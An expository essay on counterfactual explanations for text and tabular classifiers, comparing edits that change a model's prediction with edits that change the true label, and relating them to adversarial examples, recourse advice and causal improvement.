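# Counterfactual explanations: balancing a change in the true label against a search guided by the model

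## The two labels a counterfactual can change

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a film review, one label from a fixed set. People affected by its decisions often want to know why it chose a particular label, but nobody can explain the choice of a neural network with millions of parameters by reading them. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered input for which the classifier would have decided differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea from philosophy to automated decisions. It gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year and explains that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

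When the input is text, the altered input is an edited sentence. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) pairs "I liked the movie", which a classifier labels positive, with "I hated the movie", which it labels negative. The sentences differ only in the verb, so a reader can see that the verb changed the label.

The predicted label is the one the classifier assigns to the sentence. Researchers call the correct label the gold label, meaning the one competent people would assign whatever the classifier does. The two usually agree. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models after training, illustrates a disagreement with the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Its gold label is negative, but the model in the illustration,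 whose outputs are invented, gives that label a probability of only 0.18 and so predicts positive.

An edit can change the predicted label, the gold label, both or neither. Much of the disagreement over what counts as a good counterfactual is about which of these labels must change.

### The optimisation, and what it leaves out

Write f for the explained model (the classifier whose decision needs explaining), x for the original input, x′ for the edited one and y′ for the target label, the label the edit is supposed to produce. McAleese and Keane give the task in its usual form:

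minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x)

Here d is a distance that measures the size of the edit. For text, it is often the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sentence into the other. The constraint ensures that the prediction flips, and the minimisation keeps the edit small. The edit should be small because a completely rewritten review could also flip the prediction, but would not show which words led to the original one.

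Wachter and colleagues had written the same task as a single expression, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The squared term grows as the model's output moves away from the target y′, and λ sets how much that term counts relative to the distance d. They minimise over x′, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. The search works like training a neural network, except that it adjusts the data point and keeps the model's weights fixed, so any optimiser that can train the model can also find its counterfactuals. For tables of numbers, they recommend a distance that adds up the absolute change in each feature, divided by that feature's typical spread in the data, because it favours changing only a few features.

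Both expressions contain the model and the distance, but neither contains the gold label, the label a competent reader would give x′. This omission follows from the philosophy behind the method. Wachter and colleagues start from statements of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p", and point out that these describe only S's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust even though it has no bearing on whether the trust is deserved.

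The optimisation also doesn't require x′ to have a gold label. When Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data code as 0 or 1. No such student exists, so there is no correct grade to predict. Freiesleben's definitions in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) allow some inputs to have no true label, either because they are unrealistic or because experts disagree.

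Later work on text has kept the definition. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the same constrained problem and counts an edit as valid when the model assigns it the desired label. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), large language models write counterfactuals for their own predictions, and the test is whether the same model changes its answer when given the edited text in a fresh context. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), one model rewrites a text repeatedly and stops as soon as the explained model outputs the target label. The paper's main measure, the prediction flip rate, is the share of edits that change the predicted label. This is looser than the stopping rule. On news articles with four possible topics, an edit meant to change the label to Sports still counts as a flip if the model predicts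 Business instead.

The missing gold label is easy to overlook because the two labels change together in the standard examples. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review normally changes both the reader's judgment and the classifier's prediction. Some other edits change only one of the two labels.

### One review, four outcomes

The table starts from the review "The acting is superb", which has a positive gold label and which a classifier correctly labels positive. It gives one edit for each combination of outcomes. The review and the predictions are invented.

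| | Prediction changes to negative | Prediction stays positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold label changes to negative** | "The acting is dreadful": a counterfactual on the strict and the loose definition | "The acting is far from superb": an obstinate adversarial example |
| **Gold label stays positive** | "The acting is superlative": an adversarial example of the familiar, or fickle, kind | "The acting is truly superb": a harmless edit |

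Both edits in the left-hand column satisfy the constraint f(x′) = y′. Madsen and colleagues would accept only "dreadful" as a counterfactual, because they distinguish counterfactuals, which change the gold label, from adversarial examples, which keep it. Freiesleben holds that a counterfactual may have any gold label. The choice of definition affects what the usual measures mean. The prediction flip rate counts edits in the left-hand column, while the gold flip rate, the share of edits that change the correct label, counts those in the top row, so a method could in principle score 100% on one and zero on the other.

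The names "fickle" and "obstinate" come from *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022). An example is fickle if the model's prediction changes although the true label has not, and obstinate if the meaning reverses but the prediction stays the same. Older papers call these failures over-sensitivity and over-stability, or call the examples sensitivity-based and invariance-based.

Both failures occur in real classifiers. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to recognise duplicate questions. The model classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a similar question, with 92.2% confidence. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" flipped the prediction to non-duplicate. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" turns the question into its opposite, but the model still predicted duplicate, and its confidence rose to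 97.6%.

Reducing one kind of failure can make the other more common. In a second task, BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Chen and colleagues trained it to withstand synonym swaps. The share of synonym attacks that succeeded fell from 36% to 11%, but the share of antonym attacks that succeeded rose from 56% to 63%. The antonym figures depend on the assumption that swapping in an antonym changes the gold label, and Chen and colleagues concede that it sometimes does not. For example, if "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" becomes "the weather is bad, we should go out and have fun", the sentence still implies some outdoor activity.

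The names in the table also depend on the classifier having labeled the original correctly, which Chen and colleagues require in their definitions. If the classifier starts out wrong, as with the "unfulfilling suspense drama", an edit that changes only the prediction, to negative, corrects the mistake, while flipping the gold label as well leaves the classifier wrong.

When a task has more than two classes, the gold label and the prediction can both change but end up different. An edit to a news article might change the gold label from World to Sports and the prediction from World to Business. The classifier is then wrong about the edited article, and if the edit is small, the article is adversarial under Freiesleben's definition, which covers nearby inputs whose prediction has changed and is incorrect. A strict definition of a counterfactual therefore has to require both labels to change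 to the same class.

### An aim without the model, a search with it

Formally, the strict definition adds one constraint, g(x′) = y′, where g stands for the judgement of a competent reader, but it is hard to meet both constraints with one search. Madsen and colleagues see a conflict because an opposite gold label is an objective "independent of the model", yet the model's behaviour should direct the search. They rate counterfactuals highly on whether people can understand and use them, but find them weak on faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model actually does.

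*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) includes an example of the conflict, in which changing a reviewer's score from 7/10 to 4/10 flipped a classifier's prediction to negative although the review remained full of praise. The edit is an excellent explanation of the classifier because it exposes a reliance on numerical scores, but it is a poor example of a negative review. An editor who ignored the classifier and rewrote the praise as complaint would have produced a proper negative review, but might never have changed the score. Madsen and colleagues think the two aims can be reconciled, and they cite MiCE as a good example of how to combine them.

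Madsen and colleagues also offer a reason why so many methods fall short on faithfulness. Counterfactual edits are used not only to explain classifiers but also to test them and train them to be more robust. Work with these other aims, they argue, tends to make the search depend less on the model, and sometimes not at all. Someone building a test for many classifiers has good reason to keep any single one out of the process, because the test would otherwise inherit that classifier's quirks. But the same independence is a defect in an explanation, which is supposed to be about one classifier and its quirks. Madsen and colleagues therefore advise caution with methods that claim to serve both purposes.

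Methods differ in how much they use the explained model. Contrast sets, which do not use it at all, are test inputs that experts edited by hand so that the gold label changes (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*). Polyjuice, a language model that proposes edits for later selection, makes little use of the explained model. MiCE uses it much more, to choose where to edit and when to stop.

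*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) is at the far end. It attacks classifiers that read text letter by letter, using the classifier's own gradients to choose both where to edit and what to substitute. The gradient measures how the model's loss, its error on the correct label, responds to small changes in the input. For a swap of letter a for letter b at some position, HotFlip estimates the rise in loss as the gradient for b at that position minus the gradient for a. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible swap, so HotFlip doesn't have to try each one. It then searches for several swaps that work well together, though one is often enough. In a news item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%.

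The edits hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy in labelling the topics fell from 87.49% on the clean texts to 85.71% on the altered ones. These edits belong in the bottom left of the table.

Swapping whole words is different. Ebrahimi and colleagues observe that replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the sentiment of a sentence, so the model should change its label. To get adversarial examples, they had to restrict the swaps. The new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one and close to it in meaning, by a numerical measure of similarity, and words such as "the" could not be replaced. Under these rules they found only 41 examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Gradients can guide an edit towards changing the model's label (the left-hand column of the table), but they do not determine whether the true label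 changes (the row). HotFlip relied on the word restrictions to keep the true label the same.

McAleese and Keane later used a version of HotFlip to explain a BERT classifier with counterfactuals, and compared it with methods that use the classifier less or differently. On short film reviews, HotFlip changed the prediction in 63% of cases. CLOSS, in which a language model shortlists plausible words and the classifier's gradients then help to choose among them, changed it in 96%. GPT-4-Turbo, given a plain instruction and no access to the gradients, changed it in 88%, and Polyjuice in 35%.

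On a harder task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the prediction flip rate for instructing GPT-4-Turbo dropped to 42%, while HotFlip reached 88% and CLOSS 99%. Using the model being explained to guide the search seems to help most where the decisive words are not obvious to an outsider. In film reviews they are usually obvious, and a capable language model can guess them. McAleese and Keane also measured similarity to the original and fluency, but not how many of the flipped sentences had also changed their gold label.

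## Why the two requirements come apart

### A classifier that never errs

Freiesleben imagines a perfect image classifier, which gives every input its gold label. Starting from a handwritten 3, the usual search would return the most similar image that the classifier labels differently, say a 9 that looks rather like that 3. Since the classifier makes no mistakes, the image really is a 9. Every counterfactual therefore changes both the predicted label and the gold label, and no adversarial examples exist, because an adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong. Someone who edited an input only to change its gold label would also change the prediction every time.

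The argument covers only inputs that have a gold label. For those inputs, the two requirements conflict only because the model makes errors. Even a perfect classifier must output something for a law student whose race is coded as 0.3, but that input has no gold label, so the output would be neither right nor wrong.

A classifier's accuracy is an average over real data, so it does not measure how often counterfactuals change the gold label. The classifier that Ross and colleagues explained with MiCE labelled 95.9% of film reviews correctly, but the share of its counterfactuals that change the gold label could be lower. The search returns the closest input on the far side of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label switches. If the model's boundary is closer to the original than the gold boundary is, that closest input is always an error, however rare errors are elsewhere.

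Freiesleben explains why this happens so often with images. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, but the classifier has to assign one of a few labels to every point in that space. Training images from different classes also lie far apart. The closest input with a different label is therefore likely to resemble nothing in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. The input may still look normal to a person. Completely meaningless images lie further from the original, and the dangerous cases are realistic images of a kind missing from the training data.

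Later work on images supports this. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, report that standard gradient-based searches for counterfactual images tend to produce adversarial examples. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) finds that crossing the decision boundary does not guarantee that a counterfactual is close to real data from the target class.

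### Two features and two boundaries

In a small invented example of the conflict, each input has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂. The gold label is the sign of x₁, so x₂ does not affect the correct answer. But the model predicts the sign of x₁ + 2x₂, which gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

At the point (1, 0), the gold label and the model's prediction are both positive. The model's boundary is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, along the direction (1, 2). The nearest boundary point is (1, 0) − ⅕·(1, 2) = (0.8, −0.4), at a distance of 1/√5, or about 0.447. Just past that point, the prediction turns negative but the gold label stays positive, because x₁ is still close to 0.8, so the edit produces an adversarial example. The edit also explains the model very well, because it changes x₂ twice as much as x₁, in exact proportion to the model's weights.

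Changing the gold label requires lowering x₁ to zero. The shortest route leads to (0, 0), a distance of 1. The model's boundary also passes through that point, so a slightly longer step, to (−0.01, 0), flips both the gold label and the prediction. No shorter route satisfies both requirements, and this one is more than twice as long as the edit that flips only the prediction. Because it leaves x₂ unchanged, a person who saw only this edit would think that the model decides by x₁ and would miss that it gives the most weight to x₂.

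Suppose we edit (1, 1) only to change the gold label. Lowering x₁ to −0.1 makes the gold label negative, but the model's score is −0.1 + 2 = 1.9, so its prediction stays positive. The edited input would be a useful test item because it exposes an error, but it isn't a counterfactual explanation because the model's prediction hasn't changed.

The model could have a perfect test score even though it looks crude. Suppose that in real data |x₂| is always less than half of |x₁|. Then 2x₂ can never outweigh x₁, and the model is right about every real input, including (1, 0). The search for a counterfactual leads straight to the nearest crossing, (0.8, −0.4), which lies exactly on the edge of the region that real data occupy. The model's errors start immediately beyond that edge, so a test set drawn from real data would never contain one, however large it was.

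With more features, the crossing can be much closer. Suppose the model has 10,000 irrelevant features with a weight of 0.1 each, alongside x₁ with a weight of 1. In real data, x₁ is close to 1 or −1, and each irrelevant feature varies independently around zero by about 0.01. Together, the irrelevant features typically shift the score by about 0.1, so the model is almost never wrong. But if x₁ is 1 and everything else is zero, the nearest crossing is only about 0.1 away, a tenth of the distance to the gold boundary. Reaching it requires lowering each irrelevant feature by about 0.001, a tenth of its ordinary variation. Each of these changes is too small to notice, but they add up because they all lower the score.

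Researchers disagree about whether real networks fail for this reason. Freiesleben reviews several explanations, including one by Goodfellow and colleagues that resembles the adding-up just described. Tanay and Griffin suggest another, that the boundary is tilted so that it runs close to the data. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that networks learn features that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. If they are right, a model could become more accurate on test data by relying on the features that produce adversarial examples.

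### How much a better model helps

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, tested how much of the conflict comes from the model's errors. They study recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better decision. In their setting, a bank's experts review the model's recommendation and can overrule it, so an applicant gains nothing from an edit that changes only the model's recommendation. The experts' verdict serves as the gold label.

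The researchers used four tabular datasets, covering law students' grades, German credit applications, home-equity loans and reoffending. Real experts could not judge every edited case, so the researchers simulated them with a program that finds the five most similar cases in held-out data, comparing them on a chosen subset of features, and takes a majority vote. They then compared ordinary models with models trained after a random quarter of the labels had been flipped. Flipping the labels lowered accuracy by only 1.5% to 5%, but more of the resulting edits left the simulated experts' verdict unchanged. This pattern held across datasets and search methods.

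Training the models to resist attacks also helped, substantially on the law school data and less elsewhere. Leemann and colleagues also tried several weightings of the distance function that heavily penalize changes to features the model barely uses, reasoning that those features are probably irrelevant to the gold label. The gains were small, and on the law school data they were not statistically significant.

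The simulated experts only roughly approximate real ones, and their output depends on which features the researchers gave them. Still, the two requirements conflict less often as the model's predictions approach the gold label, which is consistent with the case of a perfect classifier. The results also suggest that models with modestly different accuracy can differ more in where their counterfactuals fall.

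### The same search under two names

Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations often use the same computation, as Wachter and colleagues pointed out when they proposed counterfactual explanations. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. They described the result as "a counterfactual by a different name", given the right choice of distance measure.

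Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two coincide. They assume that the model's score is linear, r(x) = w·x + b, or that a linear formula approximates it well around the input. The prediction switches where the score is zero. With ordinary straight-line distance, the search proposed by Wachter and colleagues minimises

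(r(x′) − t)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where t is the target score. Here λ multiplies the distance, whereas in the original expression it multiplied the prediction term, so a small λ now means a strong emphasis on changing the prediction. The minimum is at

x′ = x + [(t − r(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²)]·w

DeepFool's step for a linear score is

x′ = x − [r(x) / ‖w‖²]·w

Both methods move the input along w, the direction in which the score changes fastest. If the target score is zero, their formulas differ only in the λ in the first denominator. For the two-feature model, w is (1, 2), and DeepFool's formula moves (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4), the adversarial example found above. An attack by Carlini and Wagner also moves the input along w, by an amount c that the attacker sets. It reaches the same point when c = −r(x)/‖w‖².

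Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the match is exact at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), but their derivation omits a factor of 1/λ. In the two-feature example, their formula gives λ = 1.25, and the search would stop at (0.84, −0.32), where the score is still 0.2 and the prediction has not changed. The match becomes exact only in the limit as λ approaches zero. The equivalence still holds after this correction, because the original procedure by Wachter and colleagues moves towards that limit by raising the weight on the prediction until the prediction changes.

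For other values of λ, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper limits on how far apart the results can be. The distance between the counterfactual and DeepFool's output is at most

‖[(t − r(x))/λ]·(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) + [r(x)/‖w‖²]·I‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. They conclude that the outputs should be more alike when the original already lies near the boundary and when the score's gradient is small. In their tests on three datasets, no pair of outputs exceeded the limits. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the limits can be very loose. With λ = 1.25 in the two-feature example, the outputs are 0.09 apart and the formula allows 1.34. As λ shrinks, the outputs converge while the limit grows without end, because the formula also counts directions at right angles to w, along which neither method moves.

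Their direct comparisons are more informative. For each person in a census dataset, they ranked the features by how much an explanation method changed them, did the same for an attack, and scored how closely the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The search by Wachter and colleagues scored between 0.92 and 0.95 against the two gradient-based attacks. They also compared an explanation method and an attack that both use a generative model to keep edits near real data. These two methods have the same objective if they share the generative model and can change every feature, and their scores were 0.90 and 0.98. When only one method in a pair used a generative model, the scores fell to between 0.63 and 0.86. On this evidence, whether a method keeps its edits near real data affects the output more than whether it was designed to explain the model or to fool it.

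These comparisons leave out the gold label, so they cannot show how many of the shared outputs are mistakes. Leemann and colleagues, who had a simulated gold label, found that attacks often provided better recourse. In many of their tests, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the experts' verdict more often than the search by Wachter and colleagues. Attacks tend to make larger edits because their designers care less about finding the smallest one, and an edit that overshoots the model's boundary has a better chance of also crossing the gold boundary. In the two-feature example, an applicant who kept going in the same direction past (0.8, −0.4) would reach the gold boundary at (0, −2), after five times the original change.

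### What makes an example adversarial

If the same search produces both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, something else must distinguish them. Wachter and colleagues suggested two differences. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many features, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few. Altered images also seem to fall slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual should describe a possible world. They thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could describe that space better.

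Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both suggestions. Single-pixel attacks alter as few features as possible but still fool image classifiers. The two-feature example supports their view on this point. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend adds up the absolute changes, and if both features have the same spread, the nearest crossing from (1, 0) becomes (1, −0.5). That edit is easier to describe because it changes only x₂, but the gold label is still positive.

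Their answer about possible worlds is less convincing. They observe that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, so such images can exist. But an image can exist and still be unlike anything in the training data. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) uses this difference to define both kinds of example identically, except that counterfactuals fit the data distribution well and adversarial examples fit it badly. This sorts the examples correctly as long as the model errs only on unrealistic inputs. If real data covered the whole plane in the two-feature example, a point just past (0.8, −0.4) would be realistic, and the model would still be wrong about it.

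Browne and Swift hold that the two kinds of example are formally equivalent and that the important difference is whether the features mean anything to people. A loan applicant understands a change in income, but people learn little from being told that an image was classified as a building because of the redness of one pixel. Browne and Swift suggest that image classifiers might become explainable through their internal units, if researchers could find out what those units represent. The explanation could then be that a picture would have been classified as a car if the unit for hubcaps had been more active.

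This explains well why some counterfactuals are easy to understand, but an edit can be easy to understand and still deceive. Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, but the edit is still a trick. Words also have meanings, yet replacing "digital" with "digitized" made BERT misjudge a pair of questions.

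For Freiesleben, the main difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is that only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. The central argument for this view is that a perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same thing. Browne and Swift could reply that a perfect classifier has many adversarial examples under their formula, which includes any closest input with a different prediction. But they also describe adversarial examples as inputs that cause a network to misclassify, and the formula omits that condition. An attacker has no use for an altered input that the model labels correctly, so their verbal description is closer to what people mean by the term.

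*Counterfactual Training* (2026), which describes a way of training models on their own counterfactuals, explicitly departs from this criterion and treats counterfactuals as adversarial examples if the change is small enough. This is convenient in training because nobody has to supply a gold label for each edit. It would work badly as a definition for text, where swapping "good" for "bad" is a very small edit but usually reverses the correct label.

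Freiesleben adds a less important condition, that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different prediction, while an adversarial example need only be close. This matters because a more distant input can include changes that didn't affect the prediction. If a rejected applicant's counterfactual also changed her gender, she might blame the rejection on her gender even if the model ignored it. Leemann and colleagues drop this condition and accept any nearby input that flips the prediction, so they count every adversarial example as recourse, even if it is useless.

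Freiesleben's condition directly conflicts with that of Madsen and colleagues, who require the gold label to change. The table applies each view to the two edits from (1, 0) that flip the prediction.

| | Just past (0.8, −0.4): only the prediction changes | Just past (0, 0): both labels change |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | A counterfactual, and an adversarial example by another name | A possible counterfactual, but not the closest |
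| Browne and Swift | Formally both; an explanation if x₁ and x₂ mean something to people | Neither, because a smaller edit flips the prediction |
| Freiesleben | Both | Neither: not a counterfactual, because a smaller edit flips the prediction, and not adversarial, because the model labels it correctly |
| Madsen and colleagues | An adversarial example | A counterfactual |

The edit that reveals the model's weights is thus a counterfactual for Freiesleben but not for Madsen and colleagues, while the edit that hides them is a counterfactual only for Madsen and colleagues. Besides removing some unwanted counterfactuals, requiring a new gold label in this case replaces the closest one with an edit that reveals less about the model.

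Madsen and colleagues cite the MiCE paper in support of their requirement, but it supports only part of it. Ross and colleagues describe adversarial examples as edits that leave the true label unchanged, but they require only that their own edits change the model's prediction to the target label. They contrast this aim with that of researchers who change true labels to evaluate models, and they note that MiCE's edits need not resemble the ones people write for such evaluations. By Madsen and colleagues' definition, MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 in a glowing review would be an adversarial example. Ross and colleagues present it as an explanation, and it led them to check whether the classifier relied on numerical ratings in other reviews.

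## Choosing which label must change for a given use

Whether an edit has to change the gold label depends on what the edit is for. A developer who wants to know why a classifier calls a film review positive can learn a lot from MiCE's edit, which changes the rating from 7/10 to 4/10. The same edit would be a harmful training example if it were labelled "negative", because the review is still full of praise.

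### Explaining a mistake

Debugging means finding out what a classifier's decisions depend on, so an edit made for debugging has to change the prediction. If the classifier was right about the original, the developer learns something whether or not the gold label changes. The gold label matters more if the classifier was wrong. In a task with two classes, changing a wrong prediction makes it match the original gold label, so the new prediction is right if the gold label stays the same and wrong if it changes.

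Call the classes 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the prediction and g(x) the gold label. An edit that flips both labels gives f(x′) = 1 − f(x) and g(x′) = 1 − g(x). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

f(x′) − g(x′) = −(f(x) − g(x))

Suppose both the true label and the predicted label of x flip. If the classifier was right about x, the difference between the two labels stays zero. If it was wrong, the difference was 1 or −1 and only its sign changes, so a false positive becomes a false negative and vice versa.

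To turn a misclassified input into one that the classifier gets right, an edit must change exactly one of the gold label and the predicted label. Changing only the gold label means rewriting the input until the wrong answer becomes correct, but the prediction stays the same, so nobody learns what produced it. The remaining option is to change the prediction and keep the gold label.

This is a problem for the strict definition of a counterfactual. The classifier wrongly labels the "unfulfilling suspense drama" as positive, so an edit that changes both labels has to produce praise that the classifier labels as negative. If both labels must also end up the same, no edit can qualify. The formal version of the definition, g(x′) = y′, avoids the contradiction only because the target label for a misclassified input is the gold label it already has, so the constraint requires the gold label to stay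 unchanged.

With three or more classes, an edit can change both the true label and the predicted label of a misclassified input to the same third class. For example, it could turn a sports report that the classifier labels World into a business report that it labels Business. But the developer probably wants to know why the classifier chose World over Sports, which requires an edit that changes the prediction to Sports while the article remains a sports report. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues aimed each MiCE edit at the class that the model ranked second. When a two-class model is wrong, that class is the gold label, but with more classes it may not be. A developer who is investigating an error should therefore choose the target by hand.

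One of their examples comes from a reading-comprehension test with four possible answers. In the story, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane, does tricks for half an hour and lands. Mark, badly shaken, thanks him for "those two trips". George is puzzled, and Mark explains that it was his first trip and his last. The question is how many times Mark went up in the plane. The correct answer is "only once", but the model answered "twice".

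MiCE's edit replaces "two trips" in the dialogue with "tricks", and the model then answers "only once". The two men still go up once and come down once, so the correct answer has not changed, and Ross and colleagues describe the new prediction as correct. If the edit had also changed the correct answer, for example by adding a second flight, "only once" would have been another mistake.

Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer might investigate whether the model fails to understand non-literal language. A simpler possibility is that it matched "two" in the story with "twice" in the answer, and a single edit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The edited dialogue also makes less sense, since George is now surprised to hear about tricks he has just performed. This hardly matters for debugging, because the edit still traces the error to the last few sentences.

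Sometimes an edit that flips both the true label and the predicted label reveals more about an error than one that flips only the prediction. Suppose a classifier labels "not bad at all" negative and, after one word is changed, labels "not good at all" positive. Both predictions are wrong, which strongly suggests that the classifier responds to the adjective and ignores "not". Changing the original phrase to "good" would produce a correct prediction, but the developer would be less sure what caused the error.

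### Learning how a model behaves

Users may also want to learn what a model will do. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected realistic examples to teach this best and tested the idea with an online game. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a decision tree calculates how much the pack grows or shrinks. Only three plants matter. Growth rises with the amount of plant 2, provided that the diet includes one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

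Nobody told the players this rule. After every second round, the game showed them what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual. The other saw only combinations that appeared in the model's training data, which were more realistic in that sense but differed more from the player's choice.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for reasons such as rushing or repeating the same answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the realistic one. Contrary to their hypothesis, the closest group did better. Its advantage emerged over the twelve rounds of the game, though the interaction between group and round was small (p = 0.017). The difference between the groups was significant in the last two rounds, with standardised differences of 0.69 and 1.10, but not when averaged over the whole game. The t-values printed for the last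 two rounds also seem to be swapped. If so, only the difference in round 12 would remain significant after correcting for comparisons across all twelve rounds.

Players could do well in the game without understanding its rule. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, only players in the realistic group did better than chance, but the difference between the realistic and closest groups (3.2 against 2.9 correct answers out of five) was not significant. The groups rated the usefulness of the explanations similarly. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), a companion study with the same game, closest counterfactuals had helped players more than no explanation.

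The game has no gold label separate from the model, because the decision tree that generated the counterfactuals also determined how many aliens the player had. Changing the prediction was the same as changing the outcome. The experiment is some evidence for using the closest counterfactual to teach people how a model behaves, but it does not show what advice to give when the model can be wrong about the outcome.

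### Advice after a refusal

A bank's model predicts whether a borrower will repay, but does not determine it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore distinguish acceptance, which is a favourable prediction, from improvement, which is a favourable change in the real outcome (the gold label). In their example, a hospital screens visitors with a model that predicts Covid infections from symptoms and other data. A visitor who takes cough drops may be predicted to be uninfected, but is just as infectious as before. König and colleagues call this gaming, and point out that both ordinary counterfactuals and an earlier causal method can recommend it.

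They argue that such advice helps neither the institution nor the applicants. An institution that promises to honour the advice commits itself to wrong decisions. Without that promise, applicants may spend time and money following the advice and then be rejected again by a new version of the model.

Their method, ICR, looks for the action a that costs the person least, subject to

P(Y = 1 after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

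where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, x describes the person before the action, and γ is the required confidence, for example 0.95. The notation do(a) means that the person brings about the change. This is different from merely observing it. People without a cough are less likely to have Covid, but suppressing a cough doesn't cure anyone.

Estimating this probability requires causal knowledge. If researchers have equations for how each variable arises from its causes, they can infer the unobserved factors that fit a person's data, apply the action and recalculate the outcome. If they know only which variables influence which, they can estimate the action's average effect among people who share the traits it does not affect. In both cases, ICR recommends only actions on causes of the outcome, because changing a symptom or other effect takes effort without improving the outcome.

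The constraint does not involve the explained model. König and colleagues considered but rejected requiring acceptance as well as improvement. The extra requirement is redundant when improvement already leads to acceptance, and otherwise it would exclude real ways to improve that the model doesn't detect. They would rather design the decision system to accept people who improve, and they prove that this is sometimes easy. For actions on causes, the best possible predictor stays accurate on average within each group of similar people, as long as no hidden factor influences several of the variables and the new inputs resemble the training data.

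A guarantee of acceptance follows. Suppose that an action leads to improvement with probability γ, that the average score after the action is also γ, and that the model accepts anyone who scores above a threshold t. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so the share accepted, η, satisfies γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranged, this is

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of the people who follow the advice.

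König and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they could calculate whether an action had changed the real outcome. The table compares ordinary counterfactuals with the individualised version of ICR, set to a confidence of 0.95. A refitted model has been retrained on the same data and has similar accuracy.

| Data and method | Real improvement | Accepted by the model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
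|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes: ordinary | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| Three features, all causes: ICR | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect: ordinary | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| Three features, one an effect: ICR | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill: ordinary | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill: ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

In the programming data, an employer predicts skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Under ordinary counterfactuals, every applicant would polish their GitHub profile, while under ICR they would get a degree or more experience. The difference in effort depends on values that the researchers chose, which were 5 for one more unit of education or experience and 0.0001 for one more contribution to a GitHub project. Gaming the prediction is surely easier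 than getting a degree in real life too, but the exact ratio means little.

In the first row's dataset, every feature causes the outcome, so gaming is impossible. Yet only 41% of people improved, because the search stops just past the decision boundary, where the chance of a good outcome is only about even. Advice can therefore recommend the right kind of action and still fail because it recommends too little of it.

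Refitted models accepted 60% to 76% of ordinary counterfactuals in the table, so König and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that such models are unlikely to accept them. On a fourth dataset, about Covid screening, refitted models accepted all the ordinary counterfactuals, although none had improved the real outcome. Gaming can evidently still work after retraining when the new model learns from the old data.

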